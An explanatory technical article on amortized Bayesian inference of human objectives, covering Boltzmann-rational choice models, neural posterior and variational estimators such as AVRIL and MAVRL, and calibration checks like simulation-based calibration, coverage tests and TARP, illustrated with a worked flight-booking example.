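# Calibration checks for amortized inference of human objectives

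## Inferring what a person wants as a probability calculation

Amortized inference of human objectives uses a person's choices to estimate what they want. A programmer writes a simulation of people making choices and trains a neural network on the simulated choices. The trained network takes in a real person's choices and returns, in one pass, a probability for each thing that person might want. Calibration checks test whether those probabilities are right. If the network assigns each of a thousand travellers a 90% probability of wanting cheap flights, about nine hundred of them should want cheap flights.

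The problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. The networks and most of the checks come from simulation-based inference, a set of statistical methods that physicists, astronomers and neuroscientists use to fit simulators to data.

### Why one guess is not enough

A flight-booking assistant or a household robot needs a description of what its user wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the difficulty of writing that description by hand. Few travellers could say how much they would pay to save an hour, but their bookings give evidence of it. Many other kinds of behaviour also give evidence of what a person wants, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two options, pushing a robot aside or pressing its off switch. The paper treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, in which the options the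 person passed over are part of the evidence.

A person's behaviour rarely singles out one objective. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a decision problem with four states in which the same expert behaviour fits at least three reward functions, each placing the high reward on a different state. If an algorithm returns only one of the three, a system that uses the result cannot tell whether the others were nearly as plausible. Ramachandran and Amir therefore computed a probability distribution over reward functions.

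A few choices can reveal a lot about what a person wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that recommends one of three flights, sees which one a simulated traveller prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. An exact calculation that kept a probability distribution over the traveller's preferences picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human volunteers in the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%, where guessing gives 33%. The calculation had an advantage it would not have with real people, because the simulated travellers chose exactly as its model assumed.

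### Bayes' rule and the flight example

The objective θ is a set of numbers that represents what a person wants. In the flight-booking task of *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), θ is a list of weights on features such as carrier and price. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses four weights, each between −1 and 1, for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A flight's value to the person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

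A smaller example is enough to follow the arithmetic. A person wants either cheap flights or comfortable ones, and on five occasions chooses between one flight of each kind. The prior, written p(θ), is the probability of each objective before any choice comes in: here 1/2 and 1/2. The human simulator is a program that takes an objective and produces the behaviour, x, that a person with that objective is assumed to show. In this example it picks the flight that matches the objective with probability 0.9, independently each time. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that the simulator produces exactly the behaviour x when the objective is θ. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of each objective once the behaviour is in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

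p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(x | θ) p(θ) over all objectives, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the person books four cheap flights and one comfortable flight. A person who wants cheap flights produces that sequence with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, and a person who wants comfort produces it with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9. The equal priors cancel, as does a common factor of 0.9 × 0.1, which leaves

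p(cheap | four cheap, one comfortable) = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730 ≈ 99.9%

With three cheap flights and two comfortable ones, the same steps give a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, that the traveller prefers cheap flights. Each choice multiplies the odds by nine in one direction or the other, so a cheap booking and a comfortable one cancel out, and only the difference between their totals affects the odds. The prior also matters. If only one traveller in ten wanted comfort, three comfortable bookings and two cheap ones would give comfort a posterior of 50%, not 90%.

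### The Boltzmann-rational model

The figure of 0.9 is an assumption about how reliably people act on what they want. Researchers usually take such figures from the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose an option c with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · U(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′, θ))

Here U(c, θ) is the value of option c to a person with objective θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. If the matching flight is worth 1 and the other 0, setting β to about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) gives the 0.9 probability in the example. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so their choices never move the posterior away from the prior. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always chooses the better option. A four-to-one split then has probability zero under both objectives, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided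 by zero, which is one practical reason to include noise in the simulator.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models on human preferences, still calls this the standard model of human decision-making and notes that the usual approach holds β fixed. Jeon and colleagues give the model a theoretical basis by deriving it as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices on average come within a set margin of the best option. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites another derivation, in which the person starts out indifferent between the options and can spend only limited effort, set by β, on finding the best one.

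The formula is also sensitive to duplicate options. If a traveller values a cheap flight and a comfortable one equally, it gives each a probability of 1/2. If the booking site lists the comfortable flight twice, the probability of choosing comfort rises to 2/3, although nothing about the traveller has changed. The formula also uses β, the person's reliability, only to multiply value, so someone who cares twice as much but is half as reliable makes the same choices. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that behaviour alone does not identify β. Researchers also need some choices that people make under a known reward function.

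### Training a network on simulated people

Bayes' rule is easy to apply by hand with two objectives and five choices, but applying it directly to thousands of possible objectives and long records of behaviour takes a lot of computation or is impossible. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, has to avoid two sums that are generally infeasible to compute, one over the feedback a person could have given and one over all reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk through the space of reward functions that eventually visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability, but the walk has to start again for every new person.

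Simulation-based inference needs only a simulator that runs forward, from objective to behaviour. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, describe the most common version, neural posterior estimation. The programmer draws an objective θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get behaviour x, and repeats this many times to build up a large set of pairs. A neural network takes x as input and returns a distribution q(θ | x). Training adjusts the network so as to minimise

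L = average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs

If the network gives the objective that produced x a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging, compared with 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The heavy computation happens during simulation and training. Afterwards the network returns a posterior for any new person in one pass. The method is called "amortized" because the computation of one training run is spread over many uses.

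This procedure yields the same answer as Bayes' rule without using the rule, and the flight example shows why. Out of 10,000 simulated travellers, about 810 split their choices three to two. The majority of choices points to the true objective in 729 of these cases and to the other objective in 81. The choices alone do not distinguish the two groups, so suppose the network returns the same probability, a, for the majority objective in all 810 cases. Together they contribute −729 log a − 81 log(1 − a) to the loss. This contribution is smallest at a = 729/810 = 0.9, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

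Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, give the general argument. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q(θ | x) lies from p(θ | x). It is the average of log p(θ | x) − log q(θ | x) when θ follows p(θ | x), and it is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. Averaging it over all simulated behaviour gives

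average divergence = L − (average of −log p(θ | x))

The term in brackets does not depend on the network, so any change to the network that lowers L lowers the divergence by the same amount. L reaches its minimum when q(θ | x) equals p(θ | x) for all behaviour x that the simulator can produce.

The p in this argument is the posterior of the simulated world. The prior and the human simulator determine it, and real people's choices play no part. If every real traveller booked flights by tossing a coin, a perfectly trained network would still return 99.9% after a four-to-one split, when the correct answer would be 50%.

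The same derivation implies two practical limits. First, the term in brackets is usually unknown, so we cannot tell from a low value of L how close the network is to the posterior. Second, training weights each kind of behaviour by how often the simulator produces it. About 8% of the simulated travellers split their choices three to two, while 59% choose unanimously, so the network sees the fewest examples of the travellers whose preferences are most uncertain.

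### Two different errors

A probability from such a network can be wrong because the network approximates the posterior of its assumed model poorly. For example, it might return 97% after a three-to-two split when the prior and simulator imply 90%. Too few simulations, too small a network or badly tuned training can cause this error. More simulation and better training can fix it, and researchers can check for it without human data because they know the true objective of every simulated person.

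The probability can also be wrong because the assumed model is false. The network then returns exactly the 90% that Bayes' rule prescribes for the simulator, but real people do not behave like the simulator. This is misspecification. Suppose that real travellers act on their objective in 70% of their choices and not 90%:

| Split of the five choices | Posterior if choices match with probability 0.9 | Posterior if choices match with probability 0.7 |
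|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.998% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 90% | 70% |

A flawless network trained on the 0.9 simulator returns the values in the middle column, but the correct values are in the right-hand column. Further training on the same simulator only brings the network closer to the wrong values. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, find the same pattern for the Boltzmann-rational model in general. As the assumed β rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions, whether or not the person is that reliable.

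The two errors can also occur together. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a network trained on simulated ball throws and then given data from a real throw that a gust of wind carried farther than any simulated one. The network can behave erratically and return a spurious answer, rather than the very wide posterior one might hope for, because its training never covered such data.

### What calibration means for a system that acts

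A network has posterior calibration when the regions to which it assigns 80% probability contain the true objective 80% of the time. Predictive calibration is the corresponding property for forecasts of behaviour. In the simulated world, after a four-to-one split in favour of cheap flights, the probability that the person's objective is "cheap" is 99.9%, but the probability that they book a cheap flight next is only 89.9%, because even a person who wants cheap flights picks one only nine times in ten. Posterior calibration is much harder to test on real people because researchers can't observe a person's objective, whereas they can check a forecast against the next booking.

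The stated confidence matters because it governs what a system does next. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain how much the human values the action and assumes that the human decides fairly well. More uncertainty strengthens that reason, so an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. In the paper's model, the human gains most when the variance of the robot's belief equals that of the true Bayesian posterior.

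Current assistants use similar reasoning to decide whether to ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the user's intent, simulates the user's answer under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that the assistant can help actual users only if its model of them is reasonably realistic.

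Such systems may give poor confidence estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The flight example shows how a miscalibrated posterior can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a wrong booking costs the traveller 100 dollars, a clarifying question causes annoyance worth 5 dollars, and the answer reveals what the traveller wants. The assistant should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, so it asks at 90% confidence and books at 99.9%. But if real travellers follow their objective in only 70% of choices, the chance of error after a four-to-one split is 7.3%, and the assistant books when it should have asked.

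## Networks that infer objectives in one pass

Some amortized inference networks can infer objectives for any new person once trained, while others work for only one person and save effort only by covering many situations at once. This difference matters for calibration because a check needs posteriors for hundreds or thousands of simulated people whose objectives the researcher knows.

### The samplers that networks replaced

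Each choice in the flight example stood alone, but inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with behaviour that unfolds in steps. A person in a state s, such as a position in a maze, takes an action a, such as a left turn, and collects a reward R(s, a). The objective is now the reward function R. Because an action also affects later rewards, the Boltzmann-rational model uses its Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus all later rewards if the person acts optimally from then on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each further step.

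Ramachandran and Amir's sampler proposes a new reward function at every step and must solve the whole planning problem to find its Q-values, often thousands of times. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that instead proposes Q-values and recovers each reward by subtracting the discounted Q-value of the next step. This takes far less computation. On a grid of 144 cells, it cut the time per effective sample from 246 seconds to 0.8. On three control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours, while the neural method AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach the expert's level.

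### Variational inference: one network per person

AVRIL is the work of Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who replaced sampling with optimisation. An encoder network takes a state and an action and returns a normal distribution for the reward there:

q(R | s, a) = N(μ(s, a), σ²(s, a))

Training adjusts the encoder to maximise the evidence lower bound, where D is the person's recorded behaviour:

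F = average of log p(D | R) over R drawn from q − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

The first term favours reward functions that explain the behaviour. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which limits how far q moves from the prior without support from the data. Bayes' rule gives log p(D) = F + KL(q(R) ‖ p(R | D)). Since log p(D) is fixed, raising F brings q closer to the posterior.

The divergence is the reverse of the one used in neural posterior estimation. It averages over q instead of the true posterior, so q is penalized little for leaving out plausible objectives. This makes q too narrow when its shape is too simple. Suppose the data leave two rewards uncertain, each with standard deviation 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If q treats the two as independent, F is highest when each standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. q's 80% interval then contains the true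 reward only 42% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues found a correlation between rewards in a small grid world, where the reward at the goal could be negative only if other rewards were negative too.

AVRIL also takes a shortcut with the Q-values. Strictly, every reward function drawn from q needs its own. AVRIL trains one second network, Q, alongside the encoder and maximises

Σ log [exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))] − KL(q ‖ p) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

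The first sum runs over the recorded steps, and the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. The last term links the two networks by requiring the reward that the Q-values imply between one step and the next to be likely under the encoder.

AVRIL loses uncertainty because q follows a single estimate of Q. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine cells with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle. Two samplers agreed on the posterior, but AVRIL's posterior was so narrow that it made both true rewards extremely unlikely. The comparison somewhat favoured the samplers, which were given information about how moves change the agent's position. AVRIL lacked this information, which explains why it learned nothing about the unvisited obstacle, but Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the single Q estimate. AVRIL's forecasts of behaviour could also be badly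 overconfident. After one demonstration of the spacecraft landing, it gave the expert's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.005%, although only four moves were available.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by keeping a distribution over the optimal Q-values as well as the rewards. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) extends AVRIL's objective beyond control tasks to language models.

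### Four kinds of feedback in one posterior

*MAVRL* keeps AVRIL's encoder and adds a likelihood for each kind of feedback. In the formulas below, R(ξ) is the total discounted reward along a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions.

For a comparison, the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

exp(βR(ξ₁)) / (exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product over its steps of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

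For a rating on a scale from 1 to K, the model assumes that the person judges the total reward with some noise and compares the result with a series of cutpoints ψ. With F as the logistic function, the probability of rating k is

F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

On a three-point scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1, a trajectory worth 0 gets the middle rating with probability 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

For a stop, the model assumes that the person loses patience as mistakes pile up. The shortfall Δ of an action is the Q-value of the best available action minus that of the action taken. If the person has not yet intervened, they stop the agent at step τ with probability

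h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps t up to τ, λ sets how unforgiving the person is and ρ lets old mistakes fade. With λ = 0.5, no fading and a shortfall of 1 per step, the person stops the agent at the first step with probability 39% and otherwise at the second with probability 63%.

Training adds up the log-likelihoods of all four kinds, subtracts the divergence from the prior and includes AVRIL's link between rewards and Q-values. The likelihoods need no hand-set weights relative to each other, but the researchers tune the weight on the divergence. At a weight of w, the best q is proportional to p(R) · p(D | R)^(1/w), which is the Bayesian posterior only when w = 1. In the flight example, w = 0.5 would count every choice twice and raise the confidence after a three-to-two split from 90% to 98.8%. The researchers report that performance is stable over a broad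 range of weights, but they measure performance by the quality of the resulting behaviour.

The experiments use four kinds of simulated feedback (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops) in three grid worlds and three control tasks. Policies trained on the inferred reward are scored on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. In a grid world with a trap, the full mixture of feedback scored 95, while the best single kind, comparisons, scored 78. But in the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone scored 116 and the full mixture 94. *MAVRL* also gave the model false assumptions about one kind of feedback at a time, such as how noisy the answers are. In two of the grid worlds, the full mixture kept at least 90% of its score when the false assumptions were about comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38–50% when they were about demonstrations.

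These scores measure behaviour, not confidence. The main experiments show uncertainty as variance maps, with low variance along demonstrated paths and high variance where the feedback does not reach. Chan and van der Schaar offer similar evidence for AVRIL, whose standard deviation in each cell is roughly the inverse of how often the demonstrator visited it. Such maps can have the right pattern but the wrong scale, since halving every standard deviation would not change the pattern. A coverage test would count how often the true reward falls inside the stated intervals. The main experiments do not include one, although the true reward of every simulated task is known.

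Such a test is slow with AVRIL and *MAVRL* because every new person needs a new training run. Both amortize over states and actions, so one encoder returns a reward distribution for any situation, including those outside the data. The person's feedback shapes the encoder's weights during training and is not an input to the encoder. On *MAVRL*'s hardware, a run took about 4.5 seconds in a grid world and 46.5 seconds in the spacecraft task, compared with about 155 seconds for a sampler in a grid world. A check on 1,000 simulated people would take about 75 minutes in a grid world and 13 hours in the spacecraft task, plus the time to simulate the feedback. With the sampler, the grid-world check alone would take 43 hours.

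### One encoder for many people

An encoder can serve many people if it takes their answers as input. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built such an encoder for systems that learn from comparisons. They represent whatever distinguishes one user from another by a short vector z. The encoder q(z | c) reads a user's comparisons c, and a reward model r(s, z) scores any response s for a user with that z. Both networks train together on data from many users to maximise the average over users of

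average of log P(y | s_A, s_B, z) over z drawn from q(z | c) − KL(q(z | c) ‖ p(z))

Here y is the user's answer to a comparison of responses A and B, and the Bradley–Terry model gives its probability from the rewards r(s_A, z) and r(s_B, z). The terms have the same roles as in AVRIL, but the whole population now shares one set of weights, and a new user requires only one pass. An encoder can bring the divergence term to zero by ignoring the answers and returning the prior, a failure called posterior collapse.

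In the version for language models, a frozen model turns each prompt and response into a vector, a small network merges the two vectors of each comparison, and an attention layer combines all comparisons into a mean and variance for z. Poddar and colleagues tested it on two artificial users, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest, using only pairs on which the two disagree. After seeing a few of a user's choices, a GPT-2 version predicted that user's choice 75% of the time, while a single reward model for all users was right 50% of the time. With four artificial users, the figures were 61% and 53%. In simulated control tasks, the system used its uncertainty to pick the most informative questions and reached the same performance with half as many. A miscalibrated q(z | c) would weaken that gain by leading the system to pick less informative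 questions.

Posterior calibration has no direct meaning for the vector z, because z has no true value. Training creates z, and different vectors can give the same predictions. For example, changing the sign of one coordinate in both the encoder and the reward model leaves every prediction the same. We may know that a simulated user prefers honesty, but neither 0.7 nor −0.7 is the correct z for that user.

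A check has to use simulated users, in one of two ways. The researcher can simulate users with known reward functions and compare their known choice probabilities with the range implied by draws from q(z | c). Choice probabilities are a better basis for comparison than raw rewards, whose scale Poddar and colleagues found to vary greatly from one z to another. Alternatively, the researcher can use the trained reward model as the human simulator, drawing z from the prior, generating answers from the reward model and testing whether the encoder recovers z. The true z is then known, but the check tests the encoder only against the population that the reward model describes. For real users, the researcher can test predictive calibration on held-out comparisons.

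A transformer can also adapt to a person without computing an explicit posterior. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give the network a list of a person's comparisons followed by one unanswered comparison. They train it on people drawn from a population to minimise the cross-entropy of its predicted answer. The network outputs the probability of a choice, so only predictive calibration applies.

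Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this design stays wrong for some people even with unlimited data. Their transformer has one linear attention layer. It multiplies each answer (+1 or −1) by the difference in features between the two responses, averages the results into a vector m, and applies a fixed linear map to m to get the log-odds of the next answer. With a single feature whose differences are ±1, m approaches tanh(θ/2) for a person whose true log-odds are θ, and this function flattens out as θ grows. A map that is exact for θ = 1 multiplies m by 2.16, so for a person with θ = 4 it predicts an 89% chance of the preferred answer instead of the true 98%.

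The paper presents this as a limit on binary comparisons even for expressive transformers, but the proof covers only the linear layer. In the example, 2 · artanh(m) recovers θ exactly, and ordinary logistic regression does the same in higher dimensions if the comparisons vary along every feature. The theorem is better read as showing that a network can be too simple to compute the right answer under its assumed human model. Sun and colleagues address the problem by adding response times, which carry information about preference strength.

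### Networks trained on simulated people with known parameters

In *Differentiable User Models*, Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022) trained a network on about 1,000 simulated users so that an assistant could adapt during an interaction. Their simulator is a psychological model of how people's eyes search a drop-down menu. A single inference with this model had taken earlier researchers 700 hours of processor time, while the network took about 8 milliseconds per assistant action. After watching one search, the network predicted the simulated user's next moves with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for a predictor that knew the user's true parameters. In a simulated test with nested menus, the assistant cut search time by 45.7%, and an assistant that knew the user's target cut it by 46.0%.

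The simulator in this work has known parameters, but the network does not return them. It encodes each observed move as a vector, averages the vectors and returns a distribution over a learned z. Using a learned z leads to the same difficulty as in variational preference learning. Hämäläinen and colleagues list the lack of inference over predefined parameters as one of their method's compromises.

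*CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to return the parameters of simulators of decision-making, in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold. These parameters, such as the speed of the build-up and the height of the threshold, describe how a person decides rather than what they want. The same method could return reward weights instead.

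Training uses simulated pairs of θ and x, as in neural posterior estimation, where x now consists of choices and response times. An encoder compresses x into a few summary vectors that do not depend on the order of the trials. A second network then learns to turn random noise into draws from the posterior, a technique known as flow matching. The program draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution, picks a time t between 0 and 1 and forms the mixture θₜ = (1 − t)θ + tε. The network û sees the mixture, the time and the summary of x, and training minimises

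L = average of ‖û(θₜ, t, x) − (ε − θ)‖²

For a new person, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and follows the network's predicted direction back to t = 0 to produce one draw from the posterior. Repeating this with new noise gives more draws. Unlike the normal distributions of AVRIL and *MAVRL*, the distribution of these draws can be skewed, have several peaks and include correlations between parameters.

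*CogFormer* also amortizes over human models. A conventional network covers one fully specified model and must be retrained if that model changes. The wider versions also take a description of the model as input, so one network can cover a family of related models or a whole class of families. This breadth slightly reduces accuracy. With the same budget of 32 million simulations, the calibration error for a standard two-choice model was 0.022 for separate networks, 0.021 for the family network and 0.029 for the class network. These errors were measured one parameter at a time. A classifier that used all parameters jointly distinguished the family network's posteriors from those of the separate networks 69% of the time, where 50% would mean they were indistinguishable.

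The successor, CogFormerV2, covers 14.6 billion model configurations. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained it on 192 million simulated data sets in about 24.5 hours on one graphics processor. They then ran simulation-based calibration on 200,000 new data sets from 1,000 random configurations and found a calibration error of 0.021. The check was practical because it needed no further training. Each data set goes through the encoder once, and each posterior draw takes 50 steps from noise to parameters. If every data set had needed a 4.5-second training run, as in *MAVRL*'s grid worlds, the check would have taken more than ten days.

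Good calibration on simulated data did not guarantee a good fit to people. When Huang and colleagues applied the network to 72 people judging whether statements were true, the fitted model's response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average. They suggest that the error may come from the decision model rather than the network.

| Design | Training signal | What is amortized | Cost of a check per simulated person |
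|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers (Ramachandran and Amir; Bajgar and colleagues) | None | Nothing | A full sampling run, from minutes to hours |
| Variational, one person (AVRIL, from Chan and van der Schaar; *MAVRL*) | One person's feedback | States and actions | A training run, from seconds to minutes |
| Variational, many people (Poddar and colleagues) | Comparisons from many users | Users | One pass, but the learned z has no true value outside simulation |
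| In-context transformer (Sun and colleagues) | Comparisons from many people | People | One pass, for predictive calibration only |
| Simulator with a learned z (Hämäläinen and colleagues) | Behaviour of simulated users | Users and tasks | One pass, but the check must use predicted behaviour |
| Simulator with known θ (CogFormer and CogFormerV2, from Huang and colleagues) | Simulated pairs of parameters and behaviour | People and human models | One pass, with the true θ available |

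## Calibration checks averaged over simulated people

Comparing the network's posterior with one simulated person's known objective reveals little, because an objective given a 20% probability should still be the true one in a fifth of cases. But over thousands of simulated people, the stated probabilities should match the actual frequencies.

### Ranking the true objective

Simulation-based calibration (SBC), which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced in its current form, examines one number at a time. For the weight that a traveller puts on price, the steps are:

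1. Draw an objective θ* from the prior.
2. Run the human simulator with θ* to produce behaviour x.
3. Give x to the network and take L draws from its posterior q(θ | x).
4. Count the draws whose price weight is lower than that of θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, and it lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat the first four steps for many simulated people and test whether every rank from 0 to L occurs equally often.

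The reason to expect equal frequencies is that the probability of any pair of objective and behaviour factors in two ways:

p(θ*) p(x | θ*) = p(x) p(θ* | x)

The left side follows the order of the simulation, objective first and then behaviour. The right side describes the same pairs in the opposite order, with θ* drawn from the exact posterior for x. If the network's posterior is also exact, θ* and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 positions in the ordering. With nine draws, each rank from 0 to 9 has a probability of 10%.

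Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, describe this as a nested simulation. The outer loop simulates people, and the inner loop takes posterior draws, which an amortized network generates with little computation.

### Reading the ranks

The shape of the rank histogram indicates the kind of error. Suppose the exact posterior for the price weight is a normal distribution, and measure errors in units of its standard deviation. With many draws per person, four networks would give these results:

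| Network's posterior | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Histogram | True weight inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 10% | Flat | 80% |
| Half as wide as it should be | 26% | 26% | U-shaped | 48% |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 0.5% | Humped | 99% |
| Right width, centre 0.5 too high | 22% | 4% | Sloping down | 75% |

When a posterior is too narrow, the true weight is often above or below nearly all the draws, so ranks cluster at both ends. When it is too wide, the true weight usually falls near the middle of the draws. When it is too high, few draws fall below the true weight, so there are too many low ranks.

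A histogram also varies by chance. If it has 20 bars, each with a marked 95% range, about one bar will fall outside its range even when the posterior is exact. Many researchers therefore plot the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which is the share of ranks at or below each value. For an exact posterior, it follows the diagonal. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) shows how to compute a band that contains the whole curve with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the ranks are uniform. An overconfident network produces an S-shaped curve that is above the diagonal at low ranks and below it at high ranks. For the half-width posterior in the table, the curve is at 26% where it should be at 10%.

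### Expected coverage

Many regions hold 80% of the posterior probability, and coverage tests usually use the smallest, called the highest-density region. To check whether this region contains a simulated person's true objective, researchers compute the network's probability density at the true objective and at each posterior draw, then find the share of draws with a higher density than the true objective. The region contains the true objective if that share is below 80%, so researchers don't need to find the region's boundary. The fraction of simulated people whose share is below 80% gives the expected coverage at that level, and researchers can use the same shares to find the coverage at every other level.

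A coverage check can test all of a person's weights together, whereas SBC tests one number at a time. Dax and colleagues point out that coverage is more sensitive to errors in a posterior's width than in its position, so they treat rank plots and coverage plots as complementary. In the table, the shifted posterior still covers the true weight 75% of the time, even though it produces more than five times as many ranks in the lowest tenth as in the highest.

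Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, constructed a bias that highest-density coverage does not detect. Every posterior's centre is wrong by an amount that depends on the true parameter. These errors are sized so that, over the whole prior, the true parameter lands at each density level exactly as often as it should, which makes the coverage curve a perfect diagonal.

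Their alternative is TARP ("Tests of Accuracy with Random Points"). For each simulated person, the researcher picks a reference point in the space of objectives and centers a ball on it that just reaches the true objective. The person's score is the share of posterior draws inside the ball. If the posterior is exact, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1. TARP detected the constructed bias. It needs only draws and a measure of distance, so it also works for networks that produce draws but can't compute a density. In a 256-parameter test on reconstructing a distorted image of a galaxy, TARP passed an exact sampler and detected the bias in a subtly biased one using 500 simulations.

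Lemos and colleagues prove that a posterior is exact if it has the correct coverage at every level for every way of choosing the reference point, including choices that depend on the data. A real test uses finitely many simulations and one rule for choosing reference points, so passing it does not prove that the posterior is exact.

### Reliability curves for discrete objectives

When a person has one of a few possible objectives, posterior draws often tie with the true one. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) resolves these ties in SBC by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions. A reliability curve is easier to read. To make one, the researcher groups simulated people by the network's probability for the objective it rates most likely, then compares that probability with how often that objective is the true one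 in each group.

In the flight example, the exact posterior gives these results for 10,000 simulated travellers:

| Split of the five choices | Travellers | Stated confidence | Share for whom it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5,905 | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| 4–1 | 3,285 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3–2 | 810 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The bottom row alone would be a poor check. Suppose a network returns 97% after a three-to-two split. Its confidence for that group is seven percentage points too high, but its average confidence rises by only 0.6 points, because few travellers split their choices this way. If it also returned 98.1% after a four-to-one split, its average confidence would return to 99.1% and match the hit rate, even though two of the three groups would be wrong.

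### Networks that fail the checks

The best-known evidence of failure comes from *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested the main algorithms of the time on seven simulators, including a toy problem and models of epidemics, predator and prey populations and colliding black holes. They trained on 1,024 to 131,072 simulations and measured each amortized network's coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated cases. Every algorithm, including neural posterior estimation, produced credible regions that were too small on at least one simulator. The problem was worst when training used few simulations, but using many did not guarantee that the regions were large enough.

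Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage. The posteriors differ where training has left uncertainty, so their average is wider, though it was still overconfident in some cases. Amortized networks also tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit a single data set at a time. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for the others.

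Hermans and colleagues argue that inference methods should err on the side of wide posteriors. Scientists make progress by ruling out hypotheses, so wrongly excluding a true value is worse than failing to exclude a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this argument and adds that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior.

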